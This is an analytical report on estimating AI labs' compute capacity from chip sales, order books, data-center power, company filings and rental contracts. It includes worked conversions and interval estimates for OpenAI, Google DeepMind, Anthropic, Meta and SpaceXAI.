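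Identifying buyers by elimination no longer works when a supplier has more customers. Counterpoint Research's *Custom XPUs Driving Broadcom's Growth into 2026 and Beyond* (2025) reported that Broadcom had gained a fourth customer, with OpenAI "understood to have ordered" about $10 billion worth. Much of the press made the same guess. In December 2025 Tan said that the $10 billion order had come from Anthropic, for racks of Google's TPUs. For three months, anyone who relied on the press accounts would have attributed Anthropic's chips to OpenAI.

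Tan has since become more open. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* recounts a call with analysts on which he named Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as customers with growing shipments. Estimators still need to know how many chips each customer received.

Epoch AI's chip owners data combines such vendor statements with analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases. Epoch AI acknowledges that it relies heavily on the proprietary research that analysts choose to share, and that its figures are no substitute for the research they don't. The shared research may not be representative. For example, an analyst may publish a striking number to attract subscribers but share the correction only with paying clients.

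The ranges for two companies can also overlap even when it is fairly clear which owns more chips, because the estimates share errors. If Nvidia sold more chips than Epoch AI thinks, the totals for all its large customers are too low. A significant minority of chips goes to "Other" owners, mainly smaller cloud companies. The headline figures for China leave out smuggled chips, which users of the database can add separately.

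### Why order books overstate demand

Revenue reflects chips that have already been sold. To look ahead to next year, investors use order books, which are less reliable because buyers have a reason to exaggerate their demand when supply is short.

Suppose a supplier can make 100 chips and two customers need 75 each. If the supplier divides its output in proportion to orders and both customers order what they need, each gets 50. If one orders 150 instead, it gets 67 and the other gets 33. The second customer soon learns to order 150 too. Each then gets 50 again, but the order book shows demand for 300 chips when the two customers need 150.

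Hau Lee, V. Padmanabhan and Seungjin Whang called this the rationing game in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (1997), the standard analysis of the bullwhip effect. In the bullwhip effect, orders to a supplier vary more than the buyer's sales, and the distortion grows at each step up the supply chain. Besides rationing, they identified three causes: buyers place orders in large batches, stock up when prices are low, and read too much into recent demand.

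The last cause doesn't require anyone to exaggerate. In the paper's model, demand in each period depends partly on demand in the period before:

$$D_t = d + \rho D_{t-1} + u_t$$

Here $\rho$ measures how long a change in demand persists and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the random shock $u_t$. A buyer who sees demand rise orders enough to replace what it sold, plus extra stock for the higher demand it now expects. With the shortest delivery time the model allows, the variance of its orders is

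$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{orders}) = \operatorname{Var}(D) + 2\rho\sigma^2$$

If the correlation $\rho$ between demand in one period and the next is 0.5, orders have 75 percent more variance than demand, and longer delivery times increase the difference. AI chips take months to make, and TSMC and its equipment suppliers are several steps up the supply chain from chatbot users.

Cisco, which makes networking equipment, is the standard warning about inflated orders. During the internet boom its customers faced long waits, and many ordered more than they needed or placed the same order with several suppliers. Cisco built up stock to match. In the quarter that ended in April 2001, its revenue fell 30 percent, from $6.7 billion the previous quarter to $4.7 billion, and it wrote off about $2.25 billion of inventory. Some of the lost revenue reflected real demand that disappeared with the boom,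 so the case does not show how much of the fall came from inflated orders.

In 2017 and 2018, cryptocurrency miners bought many of the graphics cards that Nvidia sold through distributors as gaming products. When cryptocurrency prices collapsed, the distributors had too many cards and stopped ordering. Nvidia's gaming revenue fell from $1.76 billion in the quarter to October 2018 to $954 million in the next quarter. In 2022, Nvidia paid a $5.5 million penalty to settle US Securities and Exchange Commission charges that it had not adequately disclosed how much mining contributed to its growth. The earlier revenue was genuine, but investors had misjudged who was using the cards and how long demand would last.

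A genuine order may also never become running capacity. Broadcom's backlog stood at $110 billion in September 2025, according to Counterpoint Research, almost seven times that quarter's revenue, but a backlog does not guarantee future demand. Some of Broadcom's later commitments are conditional. Particle.news' *Broadcom Seals 2031 Google TPU Deal as Anthropic Secures 3.5GW From 2027* cites a filing in which Broadcom says that Anthropic's use of about 3.5 GW of TPU capacity depends on Anthropic's continued commercial success. Suppliers may also help finance the orders they receive. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* describes a partnership in which Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone are to enable more than 20 GW for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. Orders that depend on such financing could shrink if lenders withdraw, even if the labs still want the computing capacity.

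Data-center leases have the same weakness. Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026), in *Datacenters 2027*, count $1.3 trillion of leases signed in 2026 by mid-October, of which slightly less than $1 trillion are binding. Tenants can presumably still abandon much of the rest. (A buyer's purchase obligations, which its own filings report, are harder to escape.)

Chips also take time to install after they ship. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, if installation takes one quarter, the capacity coming into operation is about 20 percent smaller than the capacity sold in the same period.

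Export controls can leave chips unsold. After the United States restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 to China in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of inventory, which Epoch AI estimates at 600,000 to 700,000 chips. Nvidia also held about 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025, reportedly meant for Chinese customers. A count based on packaging wafers includes all of these chips, but a count based on revenue excludes them until Nvidia sells them.

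### Are buyers double-ordering AI chips?

The conditions for double ordering were present in 2026. *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026) reported that Nvidia and other chip designers faced shortages in July because TSMC's most advanced production and CoWoS lines were full. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think memory and logic chips could replace data centers and power as the main constraint in 2027 or 2028, which would make over-ordering even more tempting.

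Some orders further up the supply chain have grown as the bullwhip effect would predict. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's 20-Fab Boom Strains AI Supply* (2026) reports that TSMC's forecast of the equipment it would buy rose to 1.5 times the original in early 2026 and to 1.9 times by July. But a real increase in demand for chips would produce the same pattern, since a factory needs its equipment long before it can sell any chips.

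In one well-supported case, export controls led companies to buy memory far ahead of use. In the last quarter of 2024, 36 percent of the world's HBM, worth about $2.65 billion, went to buyers other than the four largest US chip designers. Epoch AI links this to reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling memory before US restrictions took effect at the end of December. The share fell to 15 percent in the next quarter. Treating the fourth-quarter sales as a steady rate would have greatly overestimated Chinese chip production.

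TMTPost's *郭明錤：谷歌预计将调整TPU 8t与8i系列2027年出货比重* relays a survey by Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst at TF International Securities. Kuo found that in November 2026 Google cut its planned 2027 orders for the TPU 8i, which Broadcom designs, by about 1 million chips, or 20 percent. Seyfferth (2026) reports in *Google soll 2027 ein Fünftel weniger Broadcom-Chips bestellen* that Broadcom's shares fell 11 percent.

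Kuo attributes the cut to tight supply and a lack of power at data centers, and expects Google to take more of the TPU 8t, which MediaTek designs. If he is right, Google still wants the computing but cannot get or install the original mix of chips. The end of double ordering could also produce a cut like this. Either way, a forecast based on the earlier orders would include a million chips that are no longer planned for 2027.

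TSMC denies that demand is weakening. In *TSMC Says AI Chip Orders Haven't Budged*, Faisal (2026) quotes Cliff Hou, a senior vice president at the company, as saying on November 23 that customers had not adjusted their orders. This is weak evidence against double ordering, since customers who have ordered too much have no reason to cancel while the shortage lasts. Faisal also mentions unconfirmed reports that TSMC had begun to set credit limits and demand cash for orders above them. If true, these reports are more reassuring than Hou's statement, because exaggerating an order becomes expensive when the buyer has to pay in advance.

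A chip designer can't double order by placing the same CoWoS order with several suppliers, because TSMC controls nearly all the capacity. But a cloud company can order both Nvidia GPUs and custom chips for the same future building, then install whichever arrive first.

Chip orders may also be outpacing data center construction. DIGITIMES's *AI投資疑慮突升、晶片需求反更火 供應鏈擴產腳步不停歇* (2026) reported in November that delayed data centers and problems with power and permits had revived doubts about AI investment, even as chip demand grew and suppliers kept expanding. Chips bought for a delayed data center would first appear as inventory, or as a growing gap between sales and operating capacity.

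This evidence neither shows nor rules out widespread double ordering. At Cisco, the excess became obvious only after the shortage had ended.

### Channel checks

Kuo's survey is a channel check, based on conversations with people along the supply chain. Some investors pay companies called expert networks to arrange such conversations with industry insiders. Channel checks can reveal a change months before it appears in a company's accounts. But each contact sees only part of the chain, so a supplier who loses an order may not know whether the customer has cancelled the project or switched to a competing supplier.

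Nobody appears to have published a systematic record of how accurate channel checks on AI chips have been. Analysts tend to advertise their successes, which doesn't show how often they were wrong. In one impressive example, SemiAnalysis says it told clients in August 2025 about a large increase in TPU orders for 2026, and in September that Anthropic would take at least a million TPUs. Anthropic and Google confirmed the deal in October.

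An expert interviewed for Third Bridge's *Wrapping up 2025* expected Google to deploy 2 to 3 million TPUs in 2026. The bank UBS forecast shipments of 3.7 million, according to MEXC's *The AI Chip War Heats Up* (2026). Epoch AI's estimates of Broadcom's TPU shipments for the first three quarters add up to about 1.7 million. Broadcom would have to ship nearly 2 million in the fourth quarter, about two and a half times its third-quarter figure, to reach the UBS forecast, but only 0.3 to 1.3 million to reach the expert's range. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI's figures are also an outsider's estimates, and they leave out MediaTek's TPUs, which Google's total may include.

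The best-known channel check on AI capacity concerned leases rather than chips. In February 2025, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had cancelled US data-center leases for a couple of hundred megawatts with at least two private operators. They also reported that Microsoft was converting preliminary agreements into leases more slowly, and suggested that it might have more capacity than it needed. Microsoft replied that it might adjust its pace in some areas but would keep growing in all regions. It said it still planned to spend more than $80 billion on infrastructure in the fiscal year ending that June.

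In March, TD Cowen's analysts went further, saying that Microsoft had abandoned projects totaling about 2 GW in the United States and Europe over six months, largely because it had decided not to support additional training work for OpenAI. They also said that Google and Meta had taken over some of the capacity. In April, Microsoft acknowledged that it was slowing or pausing some early-stage projects.

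Microsoft's spending did not fall. Its capital expenditure, including finance leases, was about $88 billion for the fiscal year and $34.9 billion in the following quarter alone. By then Microsoft was telling investors that it did not have enough capacity to meet demand. TD Cowen seems to have been right about the leases, and its later explanation involving OpenAI was plausible, but the suggestion of a surplus, which alarmed investors most, was wrong. Where Google or Meta took over a site, the cancellation did not reduce the industry's capacity.

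Outsiders usually can't repeat a channel check, because they don't know whom the analyst called. They can still check whether the numbers agree with one another. EconoTimes' *Jeff Pu's 5 GW SpaceX Orbital AI Forecast Exceeds Rack Calculations* (2026) did this with a forecast by Jeff Pu, an analyst at GF Securities. Pu predicted in November 2026 that SpaceX could have 5 GW of AI computing in orbit by 2028, in about 10,000 racks of 72 Nvidia GPUs each. He gave the average power of a rack as 280 kilowatts:

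$$10{,}000 \times 280 \text{ kW} = 2.8 \text{ GW}$$

Even at Pu's peak figure of 350 to 400 kilowatts per rack, the total would be 3.5 to 4 GW. Reaching 5 GW would require 500 kilowatts per rack. Pu may have been counting additional racks or other equipment, but the published figures do not include them.

The check does not test the figure of 10,000 racks. FUNDA, a research newsletter, reported an unconfirmed order for 6,000 racks and calculated 1.05 GW from it by assuming 175 kilowatts per satellite. SpaceX has not announced a 5 GW target for orbit, and it warns in its prospectus that nobody has proven orbital AI computing at commercial scale.

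## Turning power and chip counts into one lab's computing capacity

Converting a building's power into computing capacity takes two steps. The analyst works out how many chips the power can run, then multiplies by what each chip can do. The first step has to allow for everything else that draws power. An AI server contains ordinary processors, memory and networking as well as AI chips, and the hall around it contains switches and management computers. Two multipliers account for this equipment:

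$$\text{chips} = \frac{\text{IT power}}{\text{chip power} \times \text{server overhead} \times \text{IT overhead}}$$

Epoch AI takes the server overhead (1.53) and the IT overhead (1.14) from Nvidia's GB200 design. Their product is 1.74.

Suppose the cooling equipment suggests that a building has 100 MW of IT power, and that it is full of GB200 GPUs, which draw up to 1,200 watts each:

$$\frac{100{,}000{,}000 \text{ W}}{1{,}200 \text{ W} \times 1.53 \times 1.14} \approx 47{,}800 \text{ chips}$$

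Each chip's peak 8-bit performance then gives the capacity in H100e:

$$47{,}800 \times \frac{5 \times 10^{15}}{1.979 \times 10^{15}} \approx 121{,}000 \text{ H100e}$$

With H100s, the same building would hold more chips but do less computing. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and its share of the server and network brings the total to about 1,453 watts. The building could then run 68,800 H100s. An analyst who wrongly assumed it held GB200s would overestimate its capacity by 76 percent, even if they knew its power exactly.

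| Chip | IT power per chip | Chips in 100 MW | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,453 W | 68,800 | 68,800 H100e |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 871 W | 114,800 | 75,400 H100e |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2,090 W | 47,800 | 121,000 H100e |

Epoch AI calculates the overhead for Nvidia's servers from data sheets. For other companies' servers it uses the combined figure of 1.74, although their designs may differ from Nvidia's. Borrowing a figure this way can cause sizable errors. For the H100, whose own combined overhead is about 2.08, using 1.74 would give an estimate of 82,000 chips in the building, 19 percent too many.

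### Identifying the chips

Companies sometimes say which chips a site contains. When they don't, Epoch AI assumes that a new building holds the chips its owner was buying one quarter earlier. It therefore assumes a mix of TPUv6e and TPUv7 chips for a Google building that was running in early 2026, and Nvidia's B200, an early Blackwell model, for a Microsoft building that was running by the second quarter of 2025.

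The assumed lag matters most when one generation of chips is replacing another. Nvidia began selling Blackwell chips only around the end of 2024. If the lag was two quarters, the Microsoft building more likely held the older Hopper chips, and its estimated capacity would fall by roughly 40 percent.

Circular reasoning is also a risk. Epoch AI bases its figures for the chips xAI owns on its analysis of xAI's data centers, and bases its Amazon figures partly on its analysis of Amazon's data centers. Epoch AI says it avoids using those figures to infer what the same data centers contain.

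The assumed lag also affects estimates of how many chips are running worldwide. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), a lag of two quarters instead of one lowers the estimate for the end of 2025 from 16 million H100e to about 12 million.

Applying one typical lag to every chip can also cause an error. Epoch AI gives an extreme example in which a third of chips start running almost at once and the rest wait a year. If the stock of chips sold triples every year, as it did in 2025, 56 percent of all chips ever sold would be running, but applying a one-year lag to every chip would give only 33 percent.

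Even a published chip count can be ambiguous. "GB200" is Nvidia's name for a module with two GPUs, and the full server, the GB200 NVL72, contains 36 modules, or 72 GPUs. A report of "50,000 GB200s" could mean 50,000 GPUs (126,500 H100e) or 50,000 modules, which would have twice the computing capacity. In Epoch AI's experience, industry sources usually mean GPUs. The site's power can often show which is meant, because 50,000 GPUs need about 105 MW of IT power and 50,000 modules need 209 MW.

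### Who uses the chips

Even a perfect count of the chips at every site would not give one lab's capacity, because an analyst would also need to know the lab's share of each site. Forlini reports that Anthropic rents computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that its deals with SpaceX could be worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. Anthropic's software distributes work among Trainium, TPU, Nvidia and AMD chips. *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (2026), lists ten companies that supply OpenAI with chips, cloud services, data centers or energy.

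SpaceX's two Memphis sites show how quickly labs' shares of a site's capacity can change. Epoch AI estimates that the sites had about 1.4 million H100e in mid-2026. Subtracting Colossus 1, which Anthropic rents, leaves about 1.1 million for SpaceX's own lab, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). But Anthropic also rents an undisclosed share of Colossus 2. Google was due to start renting 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX in October for $920 million a month. If they are Blackwells, they equal about 280,000 H100e.

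The startup Reflection AI has a smaller deal, at $150 million a month. At Google's price per GPU, that would pay for about 18,000 GPUs. If nothing else had changed, SpaceXAI would have had at most about 800,000 H100e left, depending on Anthropic's share of Colossus 2.

For Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, the difficulty is reversed. Outsiders have a fair idea of how many chips the parent company owns, but not of how it divides them. Google said that about half of its machine-learning computing went to its cloud business in 2025. That does not give DeepMind's share, because the cloud business runs DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers and the other half also supports products such as search and advertising. Epoch AI's central guesses are that DeepMind's work took 35 percent of the cloud half and 57 percent of the other:

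$$0.5 \times 0.35 + 0.5 \times 0.57 = 0.46$$

The evidence for these guesses is thin. Epoch AI limits the cloud share by reasoning that Google probably used less computing than Anthropic to serve business customers, because it believes Anthropic had more of that market. The DeepMind estimate therefore depends partly on the Anthropic one. SemiAnalysis put DeepMind's training alone at about 40 percent of all Google's computing. Adding Google's consumer AI products could bring DeepMind's total outside the cloud business to more than half of Google's computing. That would leave nothing for search or advertising, so SemiAnalysis's figure is hard to reconcile with Google's statement.

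Meta's own statement is even less helpful. In early 2025 Meta said that most of that year's capital spending would go to its "core business", which includes the systems that recommend posts and advertisements. Its AI lab could still get more than half of the chips, because some of the core business spending may not be on AI. Suppose 70 percent of capital spending is on AI and 51 percent is on the core business. If the core business takes all of the 30 percent that is not for AI, only 21 percent of total spending has to come from the AI budget. The lab could then get 49 of every 70 dollars spent on AI, or 70 percent.

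### Estimates for five labs

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) combines these uncertain inputs in what statisticians call a Monte Carlo model. The analysts give each input a range of plausible values. A computer draws one value at random from each range, calculates the lab's capacity, and repeats this many times. The median result is the central estimate, and the 90 percent interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. These are the results for the end of 2025:

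| Lab | Median (million H100e) | 90% interval | Top divided by bottom | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 1.7 | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 2.5 | Google's chips and an estimated share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 2.0 | A rival's estimate of its power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 2.7 | Meta's chips and an estimated share |
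| SpaceXAI | 0.64 | 0.59–0.79 | 1.3 | Chip counts at Memphis |

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gave a slightly lower figure for SpaceXAI, 615,000 H100e, when the data first came out in September.

The order of the top two is close to a guess. If the errors in their estimates are independent, these intervals imply only about a 60 percent chance that OpenAI had more computing capacity than DeepMind. But Epoch AI calls it almost certain that Anthropic was well behind OpenAI. The intervals alone would suggest about a 90 percent chance that OpenAI had more than Anthropic, but other evidence also supports this ranking, such as OpenAI having raised about 50 percent more money by then.

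The intervals also depend on how well the analysts chose the input ranges. Combining the ranges by computer is consistent but adds no information about the inputs themselves. Epoch AI, for example, describes its range for the share of Meta's chips that go to the AI lab as "vibe-sy".

### OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts

OpenAI is the only one of the five labs to have published its total power over several years. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, Friar (2026) gave 0.2 GW for 2023, 0.6 GW for 2024 and about 1.9 GW for 2025. Friar did not say whether these were averages or year-end figures, or whether they meant IT or facility power.

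The figures are fairly clearly for the end of each year, because an OpenAI chart that Epoch AI reproduces is labelled "ending GW". If 1.9 GW were instead the average over 2025, capacity would have reached about 3.1 GW by December, since it was tripling every year.

The chart also labels the last figure "2025E", where the E presumably stands for "estimate", and The Decoder's *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster* described it as a projection. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI still gave the figure as 1.9 GW in a memo to investors in April 2026, so the final figure was probably close to that.

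Neither the post nor the chart's label makes clear whether OpenAI meant IT power or facility power. Epoch AI puts the chance that it meant IT power at 90 percent, partly because the technology industry usually quotes IT power, and partly because a facility power figure would imply that OpenAI has little more than 1 million H100e, which the analysts find surprisingly low.

The second reason would be circular on its own, because it uses an expected answer to interpret the evidence. But a separate model based on reported cloud spending gives a median of 1.64 million H100e, which supports the IT reading. However, a company that wants to impress investors has some reason to quote facility power, which is the larger figure, so 90 percent confidence may be a little too high. If OpenAI did mean facility power, the estimate would be up to about 30 percent lower.

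To turn the power into chips, Epoch AI assumes that the capacity OpenAI added each year had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales, after allowing for the lag. By the end of 2025 this gives about 148 Hopper GPUs for every 100 Blackwells. Using the figures for the H100 and GB200, such a mix provides about 945 H100e per megawatt:

$$1{,}900 \text{ MW} \times 945 \text{ H100e per MW} \approx 1.80 \text{ million H100e}$$

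Filling the 1.9 GW with H100s would give 1.31 million of them, and filling it with GB200s would give the equivalent of 2.30 million H100s. The assumed mix of chips therefore affects the estimate more than the rounding of the power figure does. If OpenAI received Blackwells earlier than Nvidia's average customer, it had more computing capacity than this calculation suggests.

Epoch AI's full model also includes some older A100 chips and allows for errors in the power figure. Its interval for OpenAI's IT power is 1.44 to 2.29 GW, which extends lower than it otherwise would because OpenAI may have meant facility power. Adding the uncertainty about chips gives the interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e.

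The same method gives about 100,000 H100e for the end of 2023 and 384,000 for the end of 2024. OpenAI's computing thus grew about 17-fold in two years while its power grew 9.5-fold, because newer chips do more with each watt. Growth from such a small base is hard to measure, though. If the starting figure of 0.2 GW is rounded, the true value could be between 0.15 and 0.25 GW, and power could have grown between 7-fold and 13-fold.

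The estimate for Anthropic starts from weaker evidence. In its April memo, OpenAI put Anthropic at 1.4 GW for 2025 and argued that Anthropic was short of computing. OpenAI had an obvious reason to choose a low number, so Epoch AI uses a wide range, from 1.0 to 1.9 GW. Epoch AI also assumes that Trainium2 chips accounted for about half of this power, based largely on the size of Amazon's Indiana campus. That guess has little effect, since raising the Trainium2 share from 20 to 80 percent lowers the estimate of computing capacity by only 15 percent.

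Epoch AI's central figures imply that Anthropic was using about 820,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. Anthropic said in April 2026 that it was using more than one million. The two figures are compatible because Epoch AI estimates that the Indiana campus alone added the equivalent of about 300,000 of these chips in the first half of 2026.

### How errors multiply

Errors grow quickly when an estimate multiplies one uncertain number by another. For example, a building with an estimated 200 MW of IT power probably has between 143 and 280 MW. If the analyst also can't tell whether the building holds H100s or GB200s, its capacity could be anywhere from 98,000 to 339,000 H100e.

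SpaceXAI's interval is narrow because its estimate is mostly a sum of known quantities. The company has reported 200,000 Hopper and 30,000 Blackwell GPUs at Colossus 1, and Epoch AI has good evidence for another 110,000 Blackwells at Colossus 2 by October 2025. Together these equal 554,000 H100e, which Epoch AI treats as certain in its model. It then adds 30,000 to 122,000 H100e for other sites and rented capacity, and allows a one-in-three chance that some of Colossus 2's next 110,000 GPUs were already running. Even a large error in the rented capacity would change the total by only about a tenth.

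The estimate for DeepMind is the product of three uncertain factors. The last column gives each interval as a multiple, so 1.17 means the true value could plausibly be higher or lower than the central one by up to a factor of 1.17.

| Factor | Median | 90% interval | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips Google owned | 4.98 million H100e | 4.25–5.85 million | 1.17 |
| Share of them running | 69% | 55–88% | 1.26 |
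| DeepMind's share of running chips | 46% | 32–67% | 1.45 |

If all three factors were at the bottom of their intervals, DeepMind would have had 0.75 million H100e. If all were at the top, it would have had 3.45 million. But independent errors rarely all point the same way, so their combined multiple $k$ is smaller than the product of the three:

$$k = \exp\sqrt{(\ln 1.17)^2 + (\ln 1.26)^2 + (\ln 1.45)^2} \approx 1.59$$

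Dividing and multiplying the median of 1.58 million by 1.59 gives an interval from 0.99 to 2.51 million, almost the same as Epoch AI's 1.01 to 2.55 million. If the errors tended to go in the same direction, the true interval would be wider, and could approach the extremes of 0.75 and 3.45 million.

Under this formula, the estimate would narrow most if Google disclosed DeepMind's share of its running chips. The interval would then run from 1.19 to 2.10 million, compared with 1.02 to 2.45 million if outsiders instead knew exactly how many chips Google owned.

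## Inferring capacity from company filings and contracts

Financial filings carry more legal weight than satellite images or analysts' phone calls, but most of their figures are in dollars. To convert these into computing capacity, an outsider has to know what the money buys and at what price, and companies seldom disclose either.

### What each filed item commits a company to

| Filed item | What it commits the company to | What it leaves out |
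|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | Nothing further, since the company has already spent the money | Rented capacity, and often the share that went to AI |
| Purchase obligation | Paying a minimum, often whether or not it uses the capacity | Any spending above the minimum |
| Lease signed but not begun | Paying rent once the owner hands over the building or chips | Whether the owner will deliver on time |
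| Contracted future revenue (a cloud provider's backlog) | Supplying what its customers have ordered | Usually the customers' names and the amount of computing |
| Note on a large customer | Nothing, since it describes past sales | Usually the customer's name and what it bought |

Anthropic's contracts with three cloud companies are examples of purchase obligations. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimum spending from the company's amended prospectus: $121.3 billion to Google by July 2033, $110.0 billion to Amazon by April 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft by June 2033. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. The Microsoft contract is looser because Anthropic can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not yet delivered.

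A contract's minimum payment can be far below the price of its full capacity. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* describes the Amazon deal as covering up to 5 GW. Spread evenly over ten years, the $110 billion minimum would pay only $2.2 billion a year for each gigawatt, far below any known rental price. Anthropic would presumably pay much more than the minimum if it used all 5 GW.

Amazon's cloud backlog, which was roughly $578 billion at the end of September, also includes this contract. Anthropic's minimum equals about 19 percent of that total. Under US accounting rules, if a customer can leave a contract without penalty, the backlog generally includes only revenue from the period the customer is committed to, so a large rental deal that can be cancelled on short notice may add little to it.

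Such a deal may still appear in a note on large customers. US companies must disclose any customer that provides at least 10 percent of revenue, but need not name it. SpaceX reported that "Customer B" provided 34.5 percent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5.03 billion. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter's comparison of the two companies' filings, notes that Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic. This is consistent with Anthropic's own figures, which show that it spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing that quarter. Neither company confirms the match in its filings.

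### From dollars to gigawatts

For a company that builds its own data centers, the conversion is a division:

$$\text{IT power} = \frac{\text{capital spending on AI data centers}}{\$38 \text{ billion per GW}}$$

The $38 billion is Epoch AI's estimate, made up of $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for construction, including land and utility works. A gigawatt of facility power costs less, typically $30 billion, because some of that power goes to cooling instead of servers. Epoch AI uses the same figures for every type of chip because the cost of AI chips per watt has stayed nearly flat, but it warns that real costs vary a lot with the hardware, the negotiated price and local labor.

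*SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026), an analysis from SemiAnalysis, assumes a higher cost of $50 billion per gigawatt for the capacity SpaceX will build next year. At that cost, the same spending buys 24 percent less capacity.

SpaceX's past spending gives a rough test. According to Futurum Group's *SpaceX S-1*, the company spent $12.7 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 and $7.72 billion in the first quarter of 2026. That would pay for 0.54 GW. Colossus 1, much of which xAI built before 2025, adds about 0.3 GW, bringing the total to 0.84 GW. This is not far from the roughly 1 GW that SpaceX gave for its two Memphis sites in May. Cheaper construction or leased chips, which may not count as capital spending, could explain the difference.

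Capital spending is almost useless for estimating the computing capacity of a lab that rents it. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, enough to pay for about 13 MW, or roughly a hundredth of the capacity it was using.

### The $2.7 million megawatt

One reported figure is far below these costs. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing shows its AI infrastructure* describes an earlier draft of the prospectus, reviewed by the research firm PitchBook, that put the cost of SpaceX's first two Colossus II clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt. That is $2.7 billion per gigawatt, one fourteenth of Epoch AI's figure.

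The draft's figure per megawatt almost certainly leaves out the chips. A megawatt of IT power can run about 480 GPUs in GB200 servers. Even at $38,000 each, the low end of Epoch AI's price range for the newer GB300 version, the GPUs would cost $18 million. Morningstar calls the draft's figure "roughly a fourfold improvement on the industry benchmark", which implies a benchmark of about $11 million per megawatt. That is close to Epoch AI's figure of $12 million for construction alone.

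Even as a construction cost, $2.7 million is low. SpaceX converted existing buildings in Memphis, so it may not have paid for new shells, and the figure may also exclude the power plant. SpaceX deleted the figure from the later version, so outsiders can't check how it was defined.

Leaving out the chips makes the spending look much faster to recover. Morningstar compared the $2.7 million with Anthropic's rent of $1.25 billion a month and concluded that SpaceX could recover its AI infrastructure spending in under a month. Anthropic probably rented about 520 MW at that price, as calculated below. At Epoch AI's full cost, building that capacity would cost about $20 billion, or 16 months of rent before any operating costs.

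### Anthropic's $900.9 billion

Anthropic left its total commitments blank in the prospectus it published on October 26, 2026, so readers estimated the total themselves, with figures ranging from Forlini's $567 billion to Mowshowitz's $800 billion. A week later, Anthropic filled in the total, which was higher than any of these estimates at about $895.4 billion, "substantially all of which is related to compute and infrastructure" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

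The next amendment, on November 10, raised the total to $900.9 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of this is due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, and that Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. If the second figure includes the first, the payments average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030, and then about $30 billion a year until 2045. Averaging the total over 19 years would hide that peak.

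The near-term sum is the most useful for estimating capacity. If all of it were rent, then:

$$\text{average capacity} = \frac{\text{payments due in the year}}{\text{price per GW-year}}$$

At $14 billion per GW-year (one gigawatt rented for one year), $70.7 billion would rent about 5 GW. At $50 billion per GW-year, it would rent about 1.4 GW. Nearly all the uncertainty in the result comes from the price, because Anthropic reports the payment to three digits while the two prices differ by a factor of 3.6.

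### What a gigawatt rents for

Both prices come from SemiAnalysis, and both hold up, but for different kinds of contract. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put the capacity that Microsoft supplies to OpenAI at about $14 million per megawatt a year. They also assume a "conservative" general rate of $3 per GPU-hour, which they convert to about $12 billion per GW-year. Epoch AI's figure of 2,090 watts per GB200 GPU gives nearly the same answer:

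$$\frac{10^9 \text{ W}}{2{,}090 \text{ W}} \times \$3 \times 8{,}760 \text{ hours} \approx \$12.6 \text{ billion}$$

The $50 billion is a top-of-market price that SemiAnalysis applies to very large clusters that a customer can start using within months, which few companies besides SpaceX can offer. At that price, a year's rent exceeds Epoch AI's estimate of the cost to build the data center and fill it with chips.

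Three contracts make it possible to check these prices:

| Contract | Length or exit | Payment per year | Power | Price per GW-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Volta Infra, Norway | Six years | $1.67 billion | 133 MW | $12.5 billion |
| Anthropic and SpaceX, June terms | 90 days' notice after three months | $15 billion | About 520 MW | $29 billion |
| Google and SpaceX | 90 days' notice | $11 billion | About 230 MW | $48 billion |

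The Norwegian terms come from Forkast, which does not make clear whether the 133 MW is IT or facility power. If it is facility power and the peak PUE is 1.4, the price per gigawatt of IT power rises to $17.5 billion, which is still far below SpaceX's.

Tech Times' *Google Will Pay SpaceX $920 Million A Month For Nvidia GPU Capacity* (2026) reports that the Google contract covers about 110,000 GPUs. The 230 MW estimate is based on the assumption that they are GB200s.

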